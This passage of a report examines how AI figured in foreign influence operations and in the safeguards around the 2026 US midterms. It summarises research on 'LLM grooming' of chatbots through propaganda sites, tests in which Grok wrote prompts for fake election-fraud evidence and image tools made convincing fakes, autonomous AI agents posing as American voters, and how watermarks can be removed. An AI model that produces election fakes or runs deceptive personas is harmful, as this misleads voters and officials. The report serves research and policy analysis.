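Incidents like these rarely show what AI adds to an influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025), published in *PNAS Nexus* by researchers linked to Clemson University, comes closer to showing this. It examines DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when its operators began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them with a political slant. They left some of their instructions to the model in the published text, which revealed that they were using AI.

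The site's daily output more than doubled after the change, and its articles covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

The study did not compare DCWeekly with a similar site that didn't use AI, so part of the growth may have had other causes, such as more money or the approaching 2024 American election. It also measured what the site published, not how many people read it. Some members of Congress repeated DCWeekly's best-known success, a false story that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid. That story depended on a staged video and on people willing to spread it, and more articles would not have replaced either.

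### Grading how far an operation spreads

When OpenAI closes the accounts behind an influence operation, it usually rates the operation on the Breakout Scale, which is based on whether the content spread beyond the accounts that first posted it. Ben Nimmo proposed the scale in 2020 and has since applied it as an investigator at OpenAI.

| Category | How far the content spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stayed in one community on one platform |
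| 2 | It appeared on several platforms but real users did not take it up, or they took it up on only one platform |
| 3 | Real users took it up on several platforms |
| 4 | News media or other channels outside social networks carried it |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplified it |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or another concrete action, or to calls for violence |

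Most operations receive low scores. According to The Decoder, none of those in OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, rose above Category 2. An Iranian operation that ran five fake news websites before the 2024 American election was also graded Category 2 (Engadget, *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT*). In another network, which behaved like Chinese operations, OpenAI found that the only replies to a post often came from the network's own accounts.

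Michigan Public (2024) reported Nimmo's explanation that AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not help them distribute the results credibly.

The grades are based on the channels that content reached, not on how many people saw it or what they thought afterwards. A video that a million people share on X alone could stay in Category 2, while an article in a small magazine could put an operation in Category 4. Grades can also be wrong. OpenAI first placed a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI acknowledged that later research by the French agency VIGINUM and others showed the partnerships were probably fictional.

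### Invented reporters and a fake think tank

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI described two operations that spread much further, mainly because they used other people's outlets. In the first, operators from Iran invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen online publications from July 2025, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*.

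Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (2026) reports that the operators gave ChatGPT drafts in English, had it adapt them to the requirements of particular publications, and then had it write the emails offering them to editors. Darren Linvill of Clemson, one of the researchers who studied DCWeekly, said that the copy "looked and felt and read authentic" (quoted in Ahmed, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026). Fluent English and a convincing email may be exactly what a foreign operator lacks, so AI plausibly provided real uplift here.

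OpenAI put the operation in Category 4. The publications that ran its articles were small or medium-sized, though one of them, the London-based Middle East Monitor, has almost two million followers on Facebook. The Monitor has since taken the articles down, according to VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles*. The operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian, but these typically drew likes and replies in single or double digits, many from the operation's own accounts. In internal reports, the operators used a misleading calculation that made the comments look more successful.

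According to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*, OpenAI could not tell who was behind the accounts but thought the work looked like that of a company hired to run the campaign. VOA nevertheless blamed the Iranian regime in its headline. The campaign's articles were mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, not the midterms.

The second operation came from Russia and was the first that OpenAI has placed in Category 5, because politicians in several countries commented publicly on its claims. It ran a think tank called the Social Research Center, which hired people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. These employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and to influence politics in countries such as Bolivia and Argentina.

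The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and the centre's staff produced most of its original material, so this should not be counted as AI's greatest success. OpenAI could not confirm all the claims in the reports, and the operators had even asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for. The company said both operations resembled sophisticated ones from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

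A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 used AI for even less. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the accounts promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's models wrote none of the content on the institute's site. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked there were copied from elsewhere.

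### Russian campaigns before the midterms

Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian operation that clones the websites of real news organisations. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, reported in October 2026 that the operation was trying to convince Americans that support for Israel was collapsing in both parties. It used more than 50 fake accounts on X, many posing as Israeli women, and more than 150,000 posts. Over 1,000 automated accounts boosted them. CNA reports that the campaign targeted elections in the United States, Israel and France at once.

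Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, acknowledged that few people looked at any single post, but thought the sheer number of posts and comments might have reached an audience. UNN's *Russia suspected of an online influence campaign ahead of important elections* links the operation to the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company under American and European sanctions. Press accounts of Alethea's study describe synchronised posting and cloned sites but no use of AI. Doppelgänger is therefore an example of how Russia tries to influence voters, but it provides little evidence of what AI adds.

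Two other Russian campaigns clearly did use AI. One, Matryoshka, faked videos of celebrities such as Robert De Niro and Cher attacking Democrats. Bloomberg examined 130 of its videos and false front pages from one month. Many posts gained tens of thousands of views in their first hour and then abruptly stopped gaining any, which suggests that the views came from bots, according to Deschide.md's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin*. One false video about James Talarico had 35,000 views, although the account that posted it had 35 followers and had previously written only in Japanese.

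The other campaign is Storm-1516, whose false stories DCWeekly had helped to spread. It films actors and uses AI to replace their faces. In late October 2026, a new account on X posted two such videos accusing a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen suspected bots shared them at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings did too. One video reached roughly 857,000 views within a day, according to Alethea's count in KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). X then suspended the original account and one of the large ones.

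This is the clearest exception to the pattern of low reach, though some of those views may also have come from bots. The video got its audience from the large accounts, one of which had advertised for paid partnerships.

### Chinese accounts and AI agents

China's best-known operation, Spamouflage, has posted on dozens of platforms since at least 2019. Before the midterms, the research company Graphika found linked accounts posing as American voters and questioning whether elections were honest. One had more than 200,000 followers, which it had gained as a blog about Philippine culture. Graphika could not tell whether somebody had hijacked or bought the account, according to Associated Press' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

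Linvill told the agency that there was no chance of Spamouflage tipping "any real political conversation", because it imitates Americans so badly. He thinks it has been more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora into silence. Graphika's figures support his view about American voters, since three China-linked groups of accounts on X attracted most of their attention from within their own circles. A network of 103 Facebook and Instagram profiles had limited reach even in the small electorate of Tibetan exiles, who chose a parliament in April 2026, according to DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026).

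Operators elsewhere have begun to let AI run whole accounts. *The New York Times* found that Iranian and Chinese campaigns had used freely available Chinese models to create agents that posted with little human direction, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots*. The Iranian agents, which had about 80,000 followers between them, posed as ordinary Americans to mislead journalists and politicians about public opinion. An Israeli company, IntelEye, used DeepSeek's model to run around a thousand accounts, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him, and called this a defensive experiment.

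These agents resemble the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warned about. Their effect is harder to assess than that of a fake article because they are aimed at politicians, who may misjudge public opinion and change position even if no voters have changed theirs. A following of 80,000 is more than most operations achieve, although follower counts can include other bots.

The best measurement of how much attention fake accounts get comes from Cyabra, a company that detects them. It analysed about 274,000 posts on four platforms about six races in five American states between 31 August and 19 October 2026. About one post in nine looked inauthentic, yet real users accounted for 99.8% of the views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). If the share of fake posts on X was similar, about 11% of the posts there received 0.2% of the views. Cyabra did not determine who ran the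 accounts, and it believes people operated some of them by hand. Its method relies on signs such as identical talking points and simultaneous posting, which well-designed AI personas would avoid.

View counts may understate how much bot replies affect campaigns. In Georgia, bots wrote one in four replies to the two candidates for governor. Few people may read those replies, but the candidates' staff probably do.

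### Propaganda aimed at chatbots' sources

Operators do not need to find an audience if a chatbot that people already use repeats their claims. A chatbot can pick up a claim from web pages in its training data or from pages it finds when it searches the web to answer a question. Someone who publishes enough pages could try to exploit both.

Researchers suspect that the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages, is meant to feed that propaganda to large language models, a tactic the American Sunlight Project, a research group, called "LLM grooming". The sites are awkward to use and have few human readers, yet the group estimated that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year.

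In March 2025, NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about 15 claims in three ways, from a neutral question to a request by someone who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33% of answers, rejected it in 48% and gave no useful answer in the rest. Some cited the network's own pages as sources.

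Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less in *LLM grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Of the answers they got from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually to warn about them. These references mostly appeared in answers to questions that reliable sources had hardly covered, so the researchers think the chatbots cited Pravda because little else was available.

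The two results differ partly because the tests used different methods. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network was promoting and included prompts designed to draw out falsehoods, so its 33% is a poor guide to ordinary use. The smaller figure also warrants caution because it comes from four models and a limited set of questions, and chatbots change every few months.

The two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of pages will fill many gaps in coverage whether or not its operators look for them. The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. If propagandists have corrupted the models, developers have to clean their training data. If gaps are the problem, developers can exclude known propaganda sites from search results, and news organisations can help by covering neglected subjects. Neither study measured whether any chatbot user came to believe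 a false claim.

### What American agencies found in 2026

American intelligence agencies distinguish influence (trying to sway voters or undermine their confidence) from interference (tampering with voting machines, registration or vote counting). In October 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave Congress a classified report that found plenty of influence but no sign of interference. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said that Russia was mostly attacking Democrats and that Iran's efforts had been more hostile to Trump. He added in NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing* (2026) that China was being more selective, often in local races.

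*Politico* described the same report somewhat differently. According to the summary in UA.News, Russia was targeting politicians of both parties who support Ukraine, and was using AI to produce material faster and reach a wider audience. Republicans complained that Democrats were talking selectively about Russia and playing down China. Because the report is secret, outsiders can't check either side's version.

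After the 2026 midterms, reporting by *The New York Times* and *Politico* suggested that the foreign efforts had been minimal overall. They did not surge around election day as officials had expected, and nobody found signs that hackers had reached voting systems or altered counts. This fits what Graphika and Cyabra saw, but it is an early judgement. CNN's *China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all tried to meddle* (2023) reported that the government released its assessment of the 2022 midterms in December 2023, 13 months after the vote. A similar delay would put a public assessment of 2026 in December 2027.

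The government is also reporting less on foreign threats to elections, and may be looking for them less. Its annual threat assessment for 2026 left them out for the first time since 2017. Shellenberger (2026), in *Demand For Censorship Behind Democrats’ Hyping Of Foreign Election Interference*, welcomed the omission and called the evidence for such interference thin. The intelligence centre that tracked foreign influence has closed. Warner and his counterpart in the House, Jim Himes, said Congress had not received the reports that the law requires 120, 60 and 30 days before an election.

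That leaves much of the detection to private companies, which publish what they choose. X announced in October that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts tied to Russia, China and Iran, but gave no evidence or breakdown by country, according to VOA's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to China, Russia and Iran*. By early 2024, X had already largely withdrawn from the industry's system for sharing information about such networks, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. Stanford researchers then found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had identified as part of influence operations.

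Operations that avoid public platforms are the most likely to escape all of these observers, because falsehoods that spread through private messaging apps are much harder to track. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that people who have been targeted have reasons to keep quiet, and that some attempts may come to light only much later.

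## Safeguards against election manipulation

Safeguards against election manipulation include training models to refuse to make fakes, embedding marks that reveal a file's origin, adding labels that warn voters, and punishing people who spread fakes through the courts. Most of these measures constrain companies and campaigns with reputations to protect, but they do much less to stop covert operators who use open-weight tools.

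### What AI tools refused and what they made

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. The researchers first posed as believers in election fraud, using details from the profiles and posts of real election deniers, and pressed the chatbots when they disagreed. No chatbot came to agree with the fraud claims, but many got details wrong. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a passage of the study reporting that half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix that many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

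The chatbots were responding to familiar claims, such as that voting machines were rigged, which fact-checkers have rebutted for years. They would have much less information to draw on when responding to a new false claim about a particular candidate.

The researchers then asked chatbots for 100 ready-to-use prompts that could produce fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok wrote them. Every image, video and audio tool the researchers tried then produced some convincing fakes, including a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive. Some tools partly refused, making the scene but leaving out the incriminating detail, which another company's tool added.

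In October the researchers repeated the image requests, and Ahmed reported that one company had tightened its safeguards while two had loosened theirs.

| Tool | Earlier tests | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes. Its fast version removed a "fictional" mark that the slower version had insisted on | Drew cartoons instead, and the slower version refused the fake memo outright |
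| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | No visible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

Under a new rule described in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT responds to requests for scenes of election interference, or for images that might discourage voting, with cartoons that nobody should mistake for evidence. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) describes a reporter's attempt to get a realistic picture of someone stuffing a ballot drop box. ChatGPT gave him an illustration, and when he asked again, it gave him another, better illustration.

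The cartoon rule leaves a large gap. Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that NewsGuard asked OpenAI's newest image generator for compromising pictures of 20 real candidates, ten from each party, and got 16 of them. One showed a Senate candidate at a party with Jeffrey Epstein, though there is no evidence they ever met. The rule probably didn't apply because such a picture doesn't depict election interference. With only 20 requests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

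OpenAI said it had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the 2024 election, but in March 2025 it relaxed its limits on pictures of public figures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* (2024) tested four image generators and found that 41% of attempts produced election disinformation. TRT World's *Generative AI tools can create disinformation in elections, report warns* (2024) gives 65% for Midjourney, the worst of the four. The requests differed from NewsGuard's, so the figures don't show a trend, but refusals have never been reliable.

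### Marks that travel with a file

Developers also mark what their tools produce so that others can recognise it later. One method is to attach provenance data, which most companies do in a format called C2PA. The data is digitally signed so that tampering can be detected.

1. The image generator computes a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the file. Changing even one pixel would change the code.
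2. It writes down the hash together with facts such as the tool and the date, and signs this record with a secret key that only the company holds.
3. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key and compute the hash again. If both agree, the record is genuine and nobody has altered the file since.

A provenance record is stored separately from the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and many platforms remove it when a user uploads an image. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video carrying such a record to eight large platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin.

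Google's SynthID watermarks an image by making tiny changes across all of it, which a trained detector can find but people cannot see. For text, it slightly favours certain words wherever several would do equally well, and a detector later looks for the pattern. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 because the watermark can survive a screenshot, and kept C2PA metadata because it carries more information.

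A determined person can remove either mark, as OpenAI acknowledges in the instructions for its own checking tool (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). Rewriting a text destroys most of its watermark, and users of an open-weight generator control the software and can switch the marking off. A valid mark is therefore good evidence that a picture came from a particular tool, but the absence of a mark is no evidence that a picture is real.

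The marks also help only if somebody checks them. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires large developers to put provenance data in their images and to offer a free detection tool. Norden points out that one company's tool need not read another company's marks. When the Brennan Center showed chatbots AI-made pictures, most called them authentic, even pictures they had made themselves, and some credited them to real photographers. Most of the chatbots still failed after the law took effect. Gemini improved because it checked the data in the file, and it told users that this was only one piece of evidence. From January 2027, the law also requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find.

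### Detecting fakes without a mark

If a fake carries no watermark, a detector has to recognise it by its flaws, such as odd textures or unnatural timing in a voice. Detectors learn these flaws from older fakes, so they tend to fail on newer ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) collected fakes that had circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video and nearly 2,000 images. Compared with older tests, the performance of leading open detectors fell by half on video and almost as much on sound and images. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts, whose accuracy the paper estimated at about 90%. Image and video generators have improved since then.

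Even a detector that is right 90% of the time would be too inaccurate for automatic removal. If a platform used one to check 1,000 political images, 20 of them fake, it would catch 18 fakes and wrongly flag 98 genuine images, so 84% of the flagged images would be real. Detectors are more useful for choosing which images a person should review next, but an expert's answer may take days.

### What labels do to voters

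Voters can read a visible label without special tools, but it works only if they notice it, believe it and discount what they saw. Experiments suggest that many don't. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people fake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Warnings reduced the videos' influence, but many participants who accepted that a video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt.

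Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) describes an ad from a North Carolina state senate race in which an AI-generated version of Jessica Bichler, a candidate who owns a yoga studio, twisted into impossible poses. The ad carried a disclaimer, yet supporters asked Bichler why she had agreed to be filmed.

Labelling some fakes can make unlabelled fakes look genuine. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people news headlines and attached fact-checkers' warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those headlines, but participants rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did, presumably because they assumed these had been checked. In a second experiment, this increase in perceived accuracy disappeared when the researchers also marked some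 true headlines as verified. This is a reason to attach provenance data to genuine photographs as well as to fakes.

Labels can also make people doubt true material. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 4,976 people in the United States and Britain headlines with and without the label "AI-generated". The label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Readers seem to treat the "AI-generated" label as a mild warning about accuracy, although it only describes how an item was made.

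Politicians can exploit doubt about what is real even when content carries no label. *The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, reports experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in which politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation regained some support. This worked when participants read about the scandal but generally failed when they saw it on video. It is uncertain whether video will remain harder to dismiss as fakes improve.

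Labels can also hurt the campaigns that use them. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy found that disclaimers modelled on state laws mostly damaged the candidate who paid for the ad. Straight Arrow's *The AI campaign season is here* cites a study of advertising in general, in which disclosing AI use made ads up to 31.5% less effective. This effect may discourage deceptive ads, but it also rewards campaigns that leave the label off, as most sponsors of AI ads did in 2026.

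### American law and the courts

In February 2024, after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone marketing. Callers who use them must follow the rules for recorded messages, which generally require consent before calling a mobile phone. This is narrower than the ban on AI-generated robocalls that the Las Vegas Sun described, but the newspaper was right that such rules are hard to enforce when nobody can easily identify AI content. The ruling restricts how callers reach people, whatever the message says, so it raises fewer free-speech problems than a law on deepfakes.

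No general federal law governs AI in elections, according to Bode and Groome. Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for such laws, counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes in July 2026, according to Jenkins's *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Most require deepfakes to be labeled within a set period before the vote and let a targeted candidate ask a court to order an ad's removal. Minnesota and Texas prohibit deepfakes near an election, and Maryland bans them all year. Utah also requires a disclosure in the file's metadata, according to Utah Public Radio's *Here's how AI can misinform voters* (2026).

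Several of these laws have failed in federal court.

| Law | What it did | Court decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Banned deceptive AI content about candidates and elections around voting | August 2025: violates free speech | A separate law requiring labels on campaign ads remains in force |
| California, AB 2655 | Made large platforms block or label such content | August 2025: conflicts with Section 230 | California appealed |
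| Hawaii, Act 191 | Restricted deceptive AI content in election season unless it carried a disclaimer | January 2026: violates free speech | The state settled in May |
| Montana, SB 25 | Restricts deepfakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election | September 2026: probably violates free speech | The state may still enforce it against everyone except the plaintiffs |

In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided the case under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. The ruling therefore did not depend on whether a state may regulate deepfakes at all. The appeal was still pending in March 2026, when FIRE and TechFreedom (2026), two groups that campaign for free expression and light regulation of technology, filed a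 brief against AB 2655.

The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged Hawaii's anti-deepfake law on free-speech grounds, arguing that it would stop the site from publishing jokes about candidates. American courts rarely uphold a law that restricts political speech because of its content unless the state proves that no milder measure would work. Judge Shanlyn Park found that Hawaii had not shown that existing laws were insufficient. She also rejected the disclaimer as a compromise because it would change the satire's meaning, according to The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law*. Hawaii later paid more than $118,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs, as Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* records.

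Montana's lawmakers had tried to avoid this problem by exempting satire and parody. The judge counted the exemption against the law, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026). An exemption requires officials to decide which messages are satire or parody, so the law still depends on content. States therefore risk losing in court whether or not they exempt satire. Narrow rules that make campaigns label their own paid ads look safest so far, though they have faced fewer challenges.

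### Rules in Europe, South Korea and Brazil

Since 10 October 2025 the European Union has required every political ad to disclose its sponsor, the amount paid and any targeting. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political ads in the three months before a vote. These rules apply whether or not a campaign uses AI. Meta and Google responded by ending political ad sales in the EU, which removed one of the easiest ways for any campaign, honest or not, to buy an audience.

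Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, though a 2026 amendment gave generators already on the market until 2 December. Anyone who publishes a deepfake has also had to disclose it since August, but obvious satire needs only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. The Act also classes AI systems built to influence how people vote as high-risk, which would cover a campaign's persuasion chatbot. The duties for such systems, including risk assessment and human oversight, were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to December 2027.

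South Korea bans campaign deepfakes for 90 days before an election. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (roughly $35,000). Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes for or against candidates in 2024 and required labels on other AI content in campaigns. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their registration or their seat, which is a stronger deterrent than a fine because a rich campaign can treat a fine as an expense. American courts would probably strike down such bans.

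### Company promises and government teams

Twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. They promised to develop watermarks and detection tools, and to act against deceptive fakes of candidates and false information about how to vote. An analysis by the conference, which hosted the signing, partly credits company self-regulation and new laws for AI's small effect on the 2024 elections, alongside campaign norms, voters' habits and weak technology. Nobody can separate the effects of these causes. By August 2026, Norden could no longer find the accord's website or any recent report on whether the companies had kept their promises.

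Companies continue some of this work without the accord. OpenAI bans political ads and the mass production of campaign messages, but lets campaigns use its models for tasks such as translation and planning. Anthropic uses automated classifiers and a threat intelligence team to look for misuse, and Google lets politicians search YouTube for videos that imitate their faces. Meta had the largest fact-checking system, but in January 2025 it ended its American programme, which had produced its reassuring figure for AI misinformation in 2024. These companies' investigators mostly treat election manipulation as one kind of misuse among many.

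OpenAI and Anthropic also direct voters to Democracy Works, a non-profit organisation that collects voting rules from election officials. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of seven AI services in October. About 14% of answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude was wrong one time in three on these questions and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers had run part of the test through a programming interface instead of the ordinary app. The researchers said they had compared the two and found similar results. A banner pointing to reliable information evidently helps only if the voter follows it, because a wrong deadline may still appear underneath.

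OpenAI's rule against mass campaign messages addresses the persuasion chatbots that worked well in experiments. However, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to persuade, and a campaign can avoid the rule by doing the same.

While the companies kept some of their teams, the American government closed or cut most of its own. In early 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. The cyber-defence agency CISA suspended its staff who worked on election falsehoods and stopped funding the centre through which election offices shared warnings. According to the Brennan Center's president (Waldman 2026), President Trump pushed out the remaining members of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps and funds the states, in July 2026. The Center is not neutral, as it had sued over Trump's earlier instructions to the commission.

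States run American elections, and Norden thinks they have partly made up for the loss of federal support. Nearly every vote now leaves a paper record that officials can audit, which protects the count but does not protect voters' opinions from manipulation. Bode and Groome report a wide gap between election officials and AI companies, and many officials lack the time or skills to use the available tools. Restoring federal money would not fully reverse that loss of support. Norden said many officials no longer trust the federal government, and the people they used to work with there have left.

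Officials can also warn voters about likely falsehoods before they spread, which researchers call prebunking. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested AI-written warnings as articles and as chatbot conversations. In an earlier experiment by the same group, AI-written articles reduced belief in election rumours for at least a week. Such warnings do not require identifying who made a fake or how, but like propaganda, they work only if people see them.

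### Satire, timing and reach

Supporters of deepfake laws answer the charge of censorship by saying that the laws cover only content realistic enough to deceive. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told Jenkins this, but also said that most AI content in 2026 had been labelled or clearly satirical. If so, the laws address a danger that has mostly not arrived, but they already burden satirists. Wesleyan's low count of disclaimers is compatible with her account because its total includes harmless uses such as generated handshakes. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the New York University centre, questions whether labels can do much if satire of real politicians is the main use.

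Enforcement often comes too late. Oregon was still investigating unlabelled videos in July 2026, two months after the candidate who made them had lost his primary. X removed the original posts of Storm-1516's false videos about James Talarico, but copies were still circulating a week after the videos appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026). A court order can stop a television ad with a month left to run, and the threat of losing office can deter a candidate, but neither affects foreign operators, whom American and European courts cannot easily reach.

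Most of these measures also target content, although *Don't Panic (Yet)* argues that the hard part of persuasion is reaching the intended audience. By this argument, platforms would do more good by suspending the few large accounts that carried the Talarico video than by detecting every fake. The evidence on low reach supports this, and a suspension doesn't require anyone to prove that AI made the video. The European advertising rules also target reach, since they govern who may buy ads.

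Watermarks, labels and limits on advertising don't cover the private answers chatbots give to voters' questions. Some chatbots gave voters lists of candidates to support before the midterms, according to NPR. In these conversations, voters rely on the developer's own policy for protection, and outsiders can check that policy only by asking the chatbot many questions, as the Dutch data protection authority did.
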